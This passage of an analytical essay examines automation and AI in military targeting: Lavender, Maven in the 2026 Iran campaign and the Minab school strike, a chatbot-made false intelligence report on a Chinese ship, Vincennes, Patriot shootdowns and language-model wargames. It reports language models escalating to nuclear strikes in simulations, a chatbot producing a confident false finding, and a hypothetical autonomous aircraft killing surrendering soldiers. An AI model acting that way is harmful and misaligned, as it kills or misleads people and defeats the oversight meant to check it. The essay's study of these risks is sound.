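The two sides contradict each other about whether Lavender identified people as militants. Both could be right about the checks, since a rule can require an independent examination while officers spend 20 seconds on it. The six officers are anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the records that would settle the matter. But the officers had worked with the system, and their accounts of hurried approval agreed. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, treats the case as an example of automation bias.

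On a warship, the crew's deadline is set by a missile approaching at 850 metres per second. In Gaza, if the officers are right, the hurry came from commanders who kept demanding more targets. A decision about a man asleep at home can usually wait longer, although he may move the next day. The officers also said that the score needed to count as a militant changed over time, and that a low cut-off brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The people who set the cut-off therefore also decided how many names would reach the officer who had 20 seconds to approve each one.

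### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, with 1,000 or more targets on the first day. A 2026 article in the online magazine War on the Rocks concludes that this pace left "roughly eighty-six seconds per targeting decision", but that figure is only the average interval between strikes.

According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Planners started before the first strike. The time for each target depends on how many people reviewed the list and how long they had. A team of 100 reviewers working ten hours a day for three days would have three hours for each of 1,000 targets, while 20 reviewers with a single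 ten-hour day would have 12 minutes.

The pace also fell after the first day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets after one month, so the 12,000 after the first day averaged about 400 a day. But the military may have had less time to prepare later targets, because it had already struck many of those it had planned before the war.

A better indication of where such work is heading comes from a 2024 report on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps by Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The corps wanted to make 1,000 decisions about targets in an hour, and its targeting team had about 20 people. If they shared the work equally and only one person reviewed each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The hourly figure was a goal that the corps practised for, so it doesn't show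 how anyone reviewed targets in Iran.

The corps used the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven and combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that officials credited it with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose the weapons. Maven also ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, complains that public debate concentrated on Claude and ignored Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack.

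Their authority is more useful if they can tell when the software is wrong. Military Times cites a 2024 report in which Maven was about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. That was two years before the war, and Palantir may have improved the software since. If a similar gap remained, analysts who deferred to Maven would have been replacing their own judgment with a less accurate one.

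### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the attack killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, though other counts are higher. According to Just Security, the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. A preliminary American inquiry found that U.S. forces were probably responsible.

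The school building once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. In satellite images, The New York Times (2026) found that the nearby watchtowers had disappeared and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and pink and blue walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's code for the building still marked it as a military target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the main targeting database.

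According to The New Indian Express, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site in turn, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. Reviewers who all read the same record share its error, so if the first accepts the old code and the next four rely on it too, five reviews give little more protection than one. If the five reviews were independent and each had an even chance of catching a mistake, all five would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time.

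Lack of time explains only part of this. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who thought the compound was a "deliberate" target, one that staff select in advance, and had probably been on a list compiled over decades. The military therefore had years to correct the record. Reviewers would normally recheck such targets in the last day or two before a strike. Hurry may have weakened that check, but it did not create the mistake.

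Staff cuts removed another check. Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the school. It is also unclear whether anyone vetted the target further, which the rules left optional.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people and thought software might have prevented the disaster, since even an internet search would have shown the school. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Some staff had expected Maven to find outdated information or contradictions in the intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

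The two accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake, and others may have checked less carefully because they believed the software would catch it. This would be automation bias even if Maven worked as designed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site. The public evidence doesn't show whether Maven only ranked a site already on a list made by people, and so passed on an old error, or picked out the school building by itself and so played a larger part.

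A CNN report of July 2026, summarised by Libnanews (2026), gives a different account. Three people familiar with the decisions said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, and then approved strikes that included the school. If that is right, the commanders would have trusted the software too little. Pressure to approve can lead people to accept a machine's recommendation or to disregard its warning, because following up a warning takes time that accepting a recommendation does not.

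The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing its inquiry. In October, officials said the inquiry was still going on, but people familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had been almost complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it back until after the midterm elections (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The cause was still not public on 22 November, almost three weeks after the elections, according to Шподарева's summary of an article in The Atlantic.

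Minab is one target among thousands, known because so many children died there. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, asked at the September hearing how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of the others. Without such checks, nobody can tell whether the reviewers usually caught mistakes and missed this one, or usually approved whatever reached them. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI played a part in each incident. The Pentagon is now less able to find out. In May, its inspector general found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped paying for a platform to manage the data.

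### A false report about a Chinese ship

Software can also distort a decision long before anyone proposes a target. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot some intelligence about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

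Armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which is one person's guess about how China would have reacted.

This account rests entirely on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also not known whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, or exactly what led officials to look again. An analyst without AI could have misread the cargo too. Keating quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, who says there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for such officers to be confident while seeing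 even less of the sources.

The second use of the chatbot may have done as much harm as the first. Clumsy or odd wording might have made a reader ask how the analyst knew, but a report in the usual format looks like the work of someone who followed the usual steps. A commander who approves an operation seldom sees the raw intelligence, so he depends on such signs to decide what needs a second look. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that the US government has no single standard for verifying information these tools produce.

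The case also counts against giving up on human review, because people caught the mistake, late but in time. A ship at sea takes hours or days to reach port, so the officials had time to ask another question.

### Whether to take the person out

Hill and Gerras draw the opposite conclusion for high-intensity war. Their essay takes its title from an episode of the American comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which two women must wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. The belt speeds up, and they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

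The essay argues that people working in fast AI systems will behave in much the same way. Sensors and autonomous weapons will require more decisions than people can make, so a backlog will form. Officers dislike giving up, and with their colleagues too busy to help, the officers will improvise. They may bundle many small recommendations into one approval, accept recommendations with little scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission, for example so that it handles more decisions alone or shows them less information about each one.

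Each shortcut relieves the pressure at first but creates a worse problem later. If an officer lowers the priority of some decisions, other parts of the system may act on outdated information. Hill and Gerras fear that such small changes will combine in unforeseen ways. They expect human control to become an illusion that also makes the system work worse, and they think weapons that kill without a human decision are probably inevitable.

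Hill and Gerras are persuasive about how people behave. The officers' accounts of Lavender fit the essay's description of excessive deference, and the supervisor makes the same mistake as the officer who thinks his software is right 99 per cent of the time. But Hill and Gerras don't measure how any system performs with and without people in it. They also assume that nobody can slow the pace of decisions. That is true of a missile attack on a ship, but in Gaza and Iran the side using the software largely chose how fast to strike. A commander whose staff can properly review only 200 targets a day can limit strikes to that number.

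Removing the person also lets more mistakes through. The hurried officer in the earlier example approved 24 of 30 bad targets. With nobody there, all 30 strikes would go ahead. Whether the time saved is worth six more wrong strikes depends on how much harm the delay would cause, which is small for a warehouse and may be very large for a rocket launcher about to fire.

Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to weigh human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person advised by an AI. They cite research in which people judged job applicants to be less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. If the same happens with targets, a machine's recommendation could make it easier to approve a killing. But an autonomous weapon with the old database would still have classified the school in Minab as a base, however much weight its designers gave to civilian lives.

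The War on the Rocks article agrees that armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight and also work at machine speed, but it argues that they should redesign oversight instead of abandoning it. It recommends that governments decide in advance which judgments must stay with people. In British practice, lawyers already assess whether a strike would be legal, while policy advisers assess whether it would be wise. A legal strike on a commander may still wreck secret ceasefire talks, and a person should weigh that risk, according to the article. Its boldest proposal is to use AI to continually challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

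This could help a great deal under the right conditions. Suppose a second program marks 120 of the 600 targets as doubtful, and these include 20 of the 30 mistakes. In the same ten hours, the officer can now check each doubtful target for five minutes, and he catches 18 mistakes instead of 6. But suppose the second program uses the same faulty database as the first, and so marks mistaken targets no more often than sound ones. The 120 doubtful targets then include only 6 mistakes. The officer catches 5 or 6 of them, no better than before, and nobody looks at the other 480 targets.

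The article concedes part of this, warning that software can determine which options a commander ever sees, that questioning a machine may use up the time it saved, and that people may defer to the new safeguard as they did to the old one. Chapa added at the hearing that small changes in the input can make systems that rely on statistics produce very different results, and that it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards why a system made a particular recommendation. An investigator can ask an analyst what he saw and assumed, but may not get a useful answer about the software.

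Central Command has tried something similar since Minab. It expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence and added public data on where civilians are, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir gave Maven new functions for re-examining the intelligence behind a target. Adding public data is sensible because the school had a website that the old database did not reflect. Шподарева, citing Bloomberg, reports that some defence officials and experts still warn privately that a similar disaster could easily happen again. If staff assume that the improved Maven catches every outdated record, they may check even less than before.

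Lauren Kahn, Horowitz's co-author, also thinks that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that F/A-18 fighter pilots must keep their hands off the controls during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier, because the computer handles the launch more safely. She wants armed forces to concentrate on testing, training and clear procedures. Her example works because catapult launches are much alike and the navy learns at once if one goes wrong, but the circumstances of targeting differ each time, and a mistake may stay hidden for months.

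A person adds most when he can see something the machine's recommendation leaves out. The September hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in the Iraqi city of Kirkuk in 2004. His patrol came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic in his face and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom, shooting to celebrate the wedding. Ellison had very little time, but he could look at the man himself. The people who approved the strike on Minab were looking at a record that was years out of date.

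## Errors at speed, by people and by machines

On 3 July 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, even though their data was accurate and only seconds old, unlike the data behind the Minab strike. Supporters of automation tend to cite this case. Critics tend to cite the two friendly jets that American Patriot batteries destroyed in 2003 after the batteries' computers misclassified what was on the radar.

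### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct what followed. Times are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

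| Time | Aegis data on the airliner | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
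| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Operators report that it is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Two missiles leave the ship |

The F-14 report came from a mistake with a device that queries aircraft transponders. The operator had aimed it at the area around Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The device probably picked up a code from a military aircraft on the ground. Iranian F-14s used that code, and most of the crew accepted that the airliner was an F-14. The Aegis computer held only a civilian code for the airliner throughout.

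The reported descent is harder to explain. The sailor who reported it most insistently eventually began yelling, though his console showed the aircraft climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the report on without checking his own console, and the captain was watching large screens that didn't show altitude. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously make the data fit what they expect.

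In *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, Cox (2018) blames a mix-up of track numbers. Aegis first tracked the airliner as 4474 and then as 4131, the number a nearby frigate was using for it. The computer reused 4474 for an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Captain William Rogers asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, he received accurate information about the jet.

The 1988 investigation ruled out one kind of track mix-up, but its timeline supports part of Cox's account. It lists a track numbered 4474 about 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Crew members remembered a speed of 445 to 450 knots, while Aegis never recorded the airliner above about 385. If Cox is right, the way the computer reused track numbers helped cause the human error. But that wouldn't explain why the sailor kept reporting a descent as the airliner came closer.

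The frigate, USS Sides, had a less advanced radar, but its captain, David Carlson, decided the climbing aircraft was no threat. Cox writes that Carlson correctly took it for an airliner but didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed Aegis gave the cruiser's crew a better picture.

Rogers turned the firing key himself about 3 minutes 40 seconds after he first heard of the threat. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. They also thought he had acted prudently, given what his crew told him.

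Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching and had ignored repeated warnings.

The deadline also depended on a guess about the aircraft's weapons. To drop bombs, an F-14 would have had to come within about 2 miles of the ship, which would have taken this aircraft about another 75 seconds. Rogers couldn't have used all of that time, because his own missiles needed some of it to reach their target, but a glance at the right console would have taken only a few seconds. He fired earlier partly because F-14s might carry longer-range missiles, although Cox says no intelligence showed that Iran had adapted its F-14s to carry them.

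The false account might have survived without the tapes. Crowe had first announced that the aircraft was diving outside its usual corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Some of the ship's crew sincerely remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner did not descend to that altitude until 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

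### Two Patriot shootings

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot battery had mistaken the jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed, so the battery received no signal identifying the jet as friendly.

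The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) lists "wide classification criteria" among the causes. The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and that a jet descending to land could meet them. Narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, might have excluded the jet.

The board also found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It said the crew had about a minute to decide, much longer than the ten seconds some accounts give. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture.

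On 2 April, a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, over Iraq. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the shooting in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of interference between radars. The launchers were on standby, so they couldn't fire. A superior ordered the crew to make them ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The superior may have meant only to prepare for an attack, but the order had the same effect as an order to fire.

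The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. It also criticised poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondered why nobody had fixed it.

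The panel still considered the Patriot a substantial success. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the panel counted two friendly jets shot down and nine Iraqi missiles apparently shot down. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked a third friendly fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

Friendly aircraft so outnumbered Iraqi missiles that even rare errors were dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the computer recognised all nine missiles but misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. It would then give nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An operator who knew only that the computer classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly would probably trust an alarm far too much.

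John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had spent many years working on the Patriot for the US Army, later studied the shootings. He found that crews trusted the automation too readily, and that routine drills had not taught them when to doubt it. Automation had turned operators into supervisors, and people supervise a system badly when they don't understand it well. He recommended more experienced crews and much more demanding training. Telling the existing crews to be more vigilant would probably have achieved little.

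### Why each case supports less than people claim

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described how the crew was blamed for shooting down the airliner. Aegis reported the aircraft's altitude and speed correctly, but Crowe pointed out that it had never been able to identify types of aircraft. Accurate readings don't settle whether to shoot, so for a machine to decide, someone would still have had to write a rule about which readings justified firing.

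The ship had announced that it would fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within 20 miles and ignored warnings. An automatic system following that rule would have fired about a minute and a half before Rogers did. A rule that spared climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have saved the passengers, but an attacker could have exploited it by imitating an airliner.

The Patriot cases show that a person's approval adds little if the only evidence is the machine's label. The crew facing the Tornado had no reply from the jet and a limited view of the airspace. A more sceptical crew could have waited and would probably have saved the jet, but they might have died if the label had been correct.

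People also make the mistake of not firing when they should. In May 1987, the crew of USS Stark didn't fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, and two of its missiles hit the ship, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. Rogers gave more weight to the threat a year later partly because he remembered the Stark. A comparison that counts only wrongful shots would favour any crew or machine that never fired.

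Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who recognised a false missile warning in 1983, is the usual example of a person who rightly held back. But one success is weak evidence of how often people succeed, since someone who decides correctly only one time in 20 could still get a single case right. American officers also recognised false warnings in November 1979 and twice in June 1980. Even with a success rate of only 47 per cent, people would get all four cases right about one time in 20.

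Petrov couldn't launch missiles himself, so his superiors might have prevented a disaster even if he had reported the alarm as a real attack. The known cases are also mainly ones that ended well, because an officer's mistake that started a nuclear war might have left few historians to record it.

### When automated forces react to each other

Two systems can each follow their rules and still produce a result nobody wanted. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list unexpected interactions between complex systems as one way accidents happen despite good intentions. The usual comparison for armed forces is the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss that afternoon.

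American regulators traced much of the crash to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. It aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the fast trading programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but together added only about 200 to their holdings, because much of the trading was the same contracts changing hands.

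Automated forces could create a similar loop. Suppose each side answers an attack with 20 per cent more force than it received. After ten responses, the force has grown about sixfold. At one second per response, this takes ten seconds. If commanders take five minutes over each response, it takes 50 minutes, which may give someone time to telephone the other side. A fast loop is dangerous mainly when the responses grow, because if each response is 20 per cent weaker than the attack before it, the force shrinks to about a tenth after ten responses.

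The comparison with markets fails in several ways. In 2010, an exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices. No common authority can pause both sides in a war, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. A government that paused its own weapons would also have to trust the enemy to do the same.

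Missiles take minutes to reach distant targets and launchers run out, which slows escalation, whereas a trading computer can place another order almost at once. A rapid spiral is therefore more plausible between cyber weapons, or between drones already close to each other, than between distant fleets. No publicly known war has started this way, but opposing forces have rarely let machines respond to each other without people in between.

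### Wargames and simulations

In 2020, the American research institute RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. It included a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia, in which players acted as governments with widespread autonomous weapons. Players used the weapons' settings to signal resolve, for example by allowing more autonomy. The systems' speed then led to escalation the players had not intended. The researchers also suspected that machines would be worse than people at recognising signs that an opponent wanted to back down.

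This was a single exploratory game about imagined weapons, so it can't show how likely such escalation is. The players may also have taken risks they would have avoided with real lives at stake. But the game does suggest a danger that a technical test of one weapon would miss. A government may raise the autonomy of its weapons as a warning, and so lose some of its ability to stop once the warning has worked.

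Newer simulations have used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, three newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games.

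Neither study compared the models with people playing the same games. Max Lamparth and colleagues did so in 2024, with 214 national security experts playing through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models often chose similar actions, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on details of the setup.

These results are a warning against letting language models manage a crisis, but they are weak evidence about automatic air defence. The models took turns choosing from written options, with no missile approaching. A model might also choose a nuclear attack because the game offers one, or because escalation often comes next in the stories in its training data. RAND's game was closer to the case of weapons that react in seconds, but nobody has run it often enough to estimate a rate.

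### Frightened people and identical machines

The legal scholar Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that machines will eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. In his view, critics compare weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his fear. Real soldiers are often exhausted, frightened and misled by first impressions.

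Heller cites a study in which 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they couldn't positively identify as combatants. In a 1995 experiment, Patriot operators judged aircraft whose movements gave conflicting clues. Misleading information influenced them more if it came early, much as the mistaken F-14 report influenced the crew of the Vincennes. Heller also cites the 2021 American drone strike in Kabul, whose operators expected an attack from a particular kind of car and discounted signs that the people they were watching were civilians. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

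Software doesn't get tired or fear for its life, so it could wait for better evidence when a soldier might shoot to save himself. Heller also expects better sensors to help it aim more accurately. He concedes that machines will struggle in some settings, but doubts that people do much better there. This is a good answer to the assumption that human judgment is reliable, but most of his evidence is about people's failings, and his conclusion about machines is a forecast. Even a system that never tires would repeat the same mistake if its criteria were wrong.

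A software error is more dangerous when many weapons run the same software. Suppose 100 batteries each meet one friendly aircraft of the same unusual type. If their crews decide independently and each has a 2 per cent chance of firing by mistake, two batteries will fire on average. If instead all 100 use the same software, with a 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes it fire at this type of aircraft every time, the average falls to one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 batteries will fire.

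A single update can correct a shared fault in every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its crews one by one. But somebody has to notice the fault in time. Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot killed White, though the computer had made a different kind of mistake. An enemy who discovers a shared weakness can exploit it everywhere before the update arrives.

Human errors are not fully independent either. Heller describes experiments in which police officers mistakenly shot Black suspects more often than white ones, a bias that many officers shared. Aboard the Vincennes, one false report misled most of the control room. Still, people with different training and information sometimes avoid an error that others share, as did Carlson on the Sides and the officer who suggested that the aircraft was commercial. Running identical programs on the same data doesn't provide this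 check.

Machine errors can also be harder to anticipate. The sailor who reported the false descent was yelling, which might have warned his superior to check. ARI argues that modern machine-learning systems can fail without such a warning, because they may give confident answers even in surroundings unlike their training data. A program trained on overhead pictures of Houston, for example, might perform badly over Russia or Germany. Older systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow written rules that engineers can trace afterwards, which makes failures easier to investigate, but a Patriot still shot down the Tornado.

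Testing can reveal some of these faults before a war. To be 95 per cent confident that a system mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for an enemy, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without an error. In a conflict with 41,000 friendly flights, that error rate could still produce about four mistakes. The trials must also resemble the flights the system will meet, because testers would learn little about how it treats a Tornado with a failed transponder from 30,000 passes by jets with working ones.

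## Who is responsible once the machine decides

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had followed their rules and trusted their computer, and it is hard to name anyone who did something seriously wrong. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether autonomous weapons will make such cases common, and whether anyone could fairly be held responsible for the resulting deaths.

### Control and knowledge

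People are usually responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew the facts that mattered. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug because a factory mislabelled the bottle lacks knowledge. Neither is to blame, unless the driver had skipped the servicing or the nurse had noticed something odd and carried on.

Both conditions weaken as the last human decision moves from the shot to the settings.

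| Last human decision | What the person controls | What the person knows about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at a truck in plain view | Whether to hit this truck | How it looks now, and who is near it |
| Locking a drone onto a truck 1 km away, just before the link fails | Which object the drone attacks | How it looked 40 seconds before impact |
| Authorising attacks in an area for one hour | The area, the period and the class of target | Which vehicles are probably there |
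| Writing the criteria for recognising a target | What counts as a target in every attack | Nothing about any particular vehicle |

Control and knowledge can also be split between different people. The engineer who writes the criteria influences every attack but never sees a target, while an operator may see the target clearly but have no time to stop the shot.

### Machines that learn

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias explains that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine describes how it will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as described. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

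A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to passenger traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The lift also learns by trying things out, so some mistakes are unavoidable.

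Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of what such machines do, because neither the maker nor the operator could control or predict it. He adds that society can't do without these machines, because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as planetary exploration or automated diagnosis. He therefore argues that society must find a new way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

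The argument is valid, but its premises fit weapons poorly. The Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot follow written rules. An armed force can also freeze a newer program before deployment so that it doesn't learn during combat. A frozen neural network is still hard to understand. As Matthias points out, what it has learned is spread over numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so engineers have to infer its behaviour from tests. But tests can at least measure how often it is wrong.

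Matthias replies that a statistic doesn't guarantee against a particular error. He treats as a separate question whether a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without a proper warning. For weapons, that question matters more. A general who buys drones knowing that they mistake one tractor in 80 for a tank can predict that they will hit some tractors, even if he can't predict which ones. An armed force can also decline to use a weapon, though it may lose battles as a result.

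Matthias later looked outside the theory of machines for a way to close the responsibility gap. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow turned the problem into an argument against the weapons themselves in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft has its reasons, perhaps that prisoners are costly to guard. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

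1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for this bombing. They may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and the more it chooses for itself, the less they control what it does.
3. The commanding officer can't either. He sent the aircraft, but he didn't choose its target, and his orders didn't determine its choice.
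4. Nor can the machine, because responsibility implies that punishment would make sense, and a machine can't suffer.
5. Since nobody else is left, using such weapons is wrong.

He defends the opening premise as a matter of respect. If nobody has to answer for killing enemy soldiers, "we treat our enemy like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. He supports the middle premises by comparing the aircraft to a child soldier. A child can choose whom to shoot, so the commander doesn't fully control the killing, but a child doesn't understand enough to deserve punishment for it.

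Sparrow limits his argument to machines that choose for reasons of their own. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, where whoever orders the firing is responsible for shells that go astray. So his argument doesn't apply to a Phalanx in automatic mode, and it probably doesn't apply to a drone that attacks whatever matches a list.

The premise about the commander is the easiest to attack. If tests show roughly how the aircraft will behave, he accepts a known risk, as a gunner does, and if they don't, he is reckless to send it. He seems responsible in both cases. Filler makes the second point, arguing that commanders must not use a system they can't reliably understand in the situation at hand.

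A weapon might still behave well in thousands of tests and then do something terrible that no one had reason to expect. Sparrow allows for freak accidents, which also happen with ordinary weapons, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. A weapon whose unforeseeable errors are very rare may therefore satisfy his opening premise.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, which also published Sparrow's article, contends that his argument rests on an incoherent idea. It is indeed odd to describe a machine as choosing for its own reasons but incapable of responsibility. If the machine really chooses, it looks like an agent that could take the blame, and if it only carries out what people wrote into it, the choices are theirs. Sparrow's answer is to compare the machine to a child soldier, who really does choose without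 being fully responsible. But children grow into adults with a conscience, and it is unclear whether any machine will ever be as much of an agent as even a child.

The premise that a machine can't be held responsible depends on tying responsibility to suffering. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense. Courts already fine companies, which can't suffer either. But a company has its own money and managers who want to keep it, whereas a drone's owner would have to pay the drone's fine.

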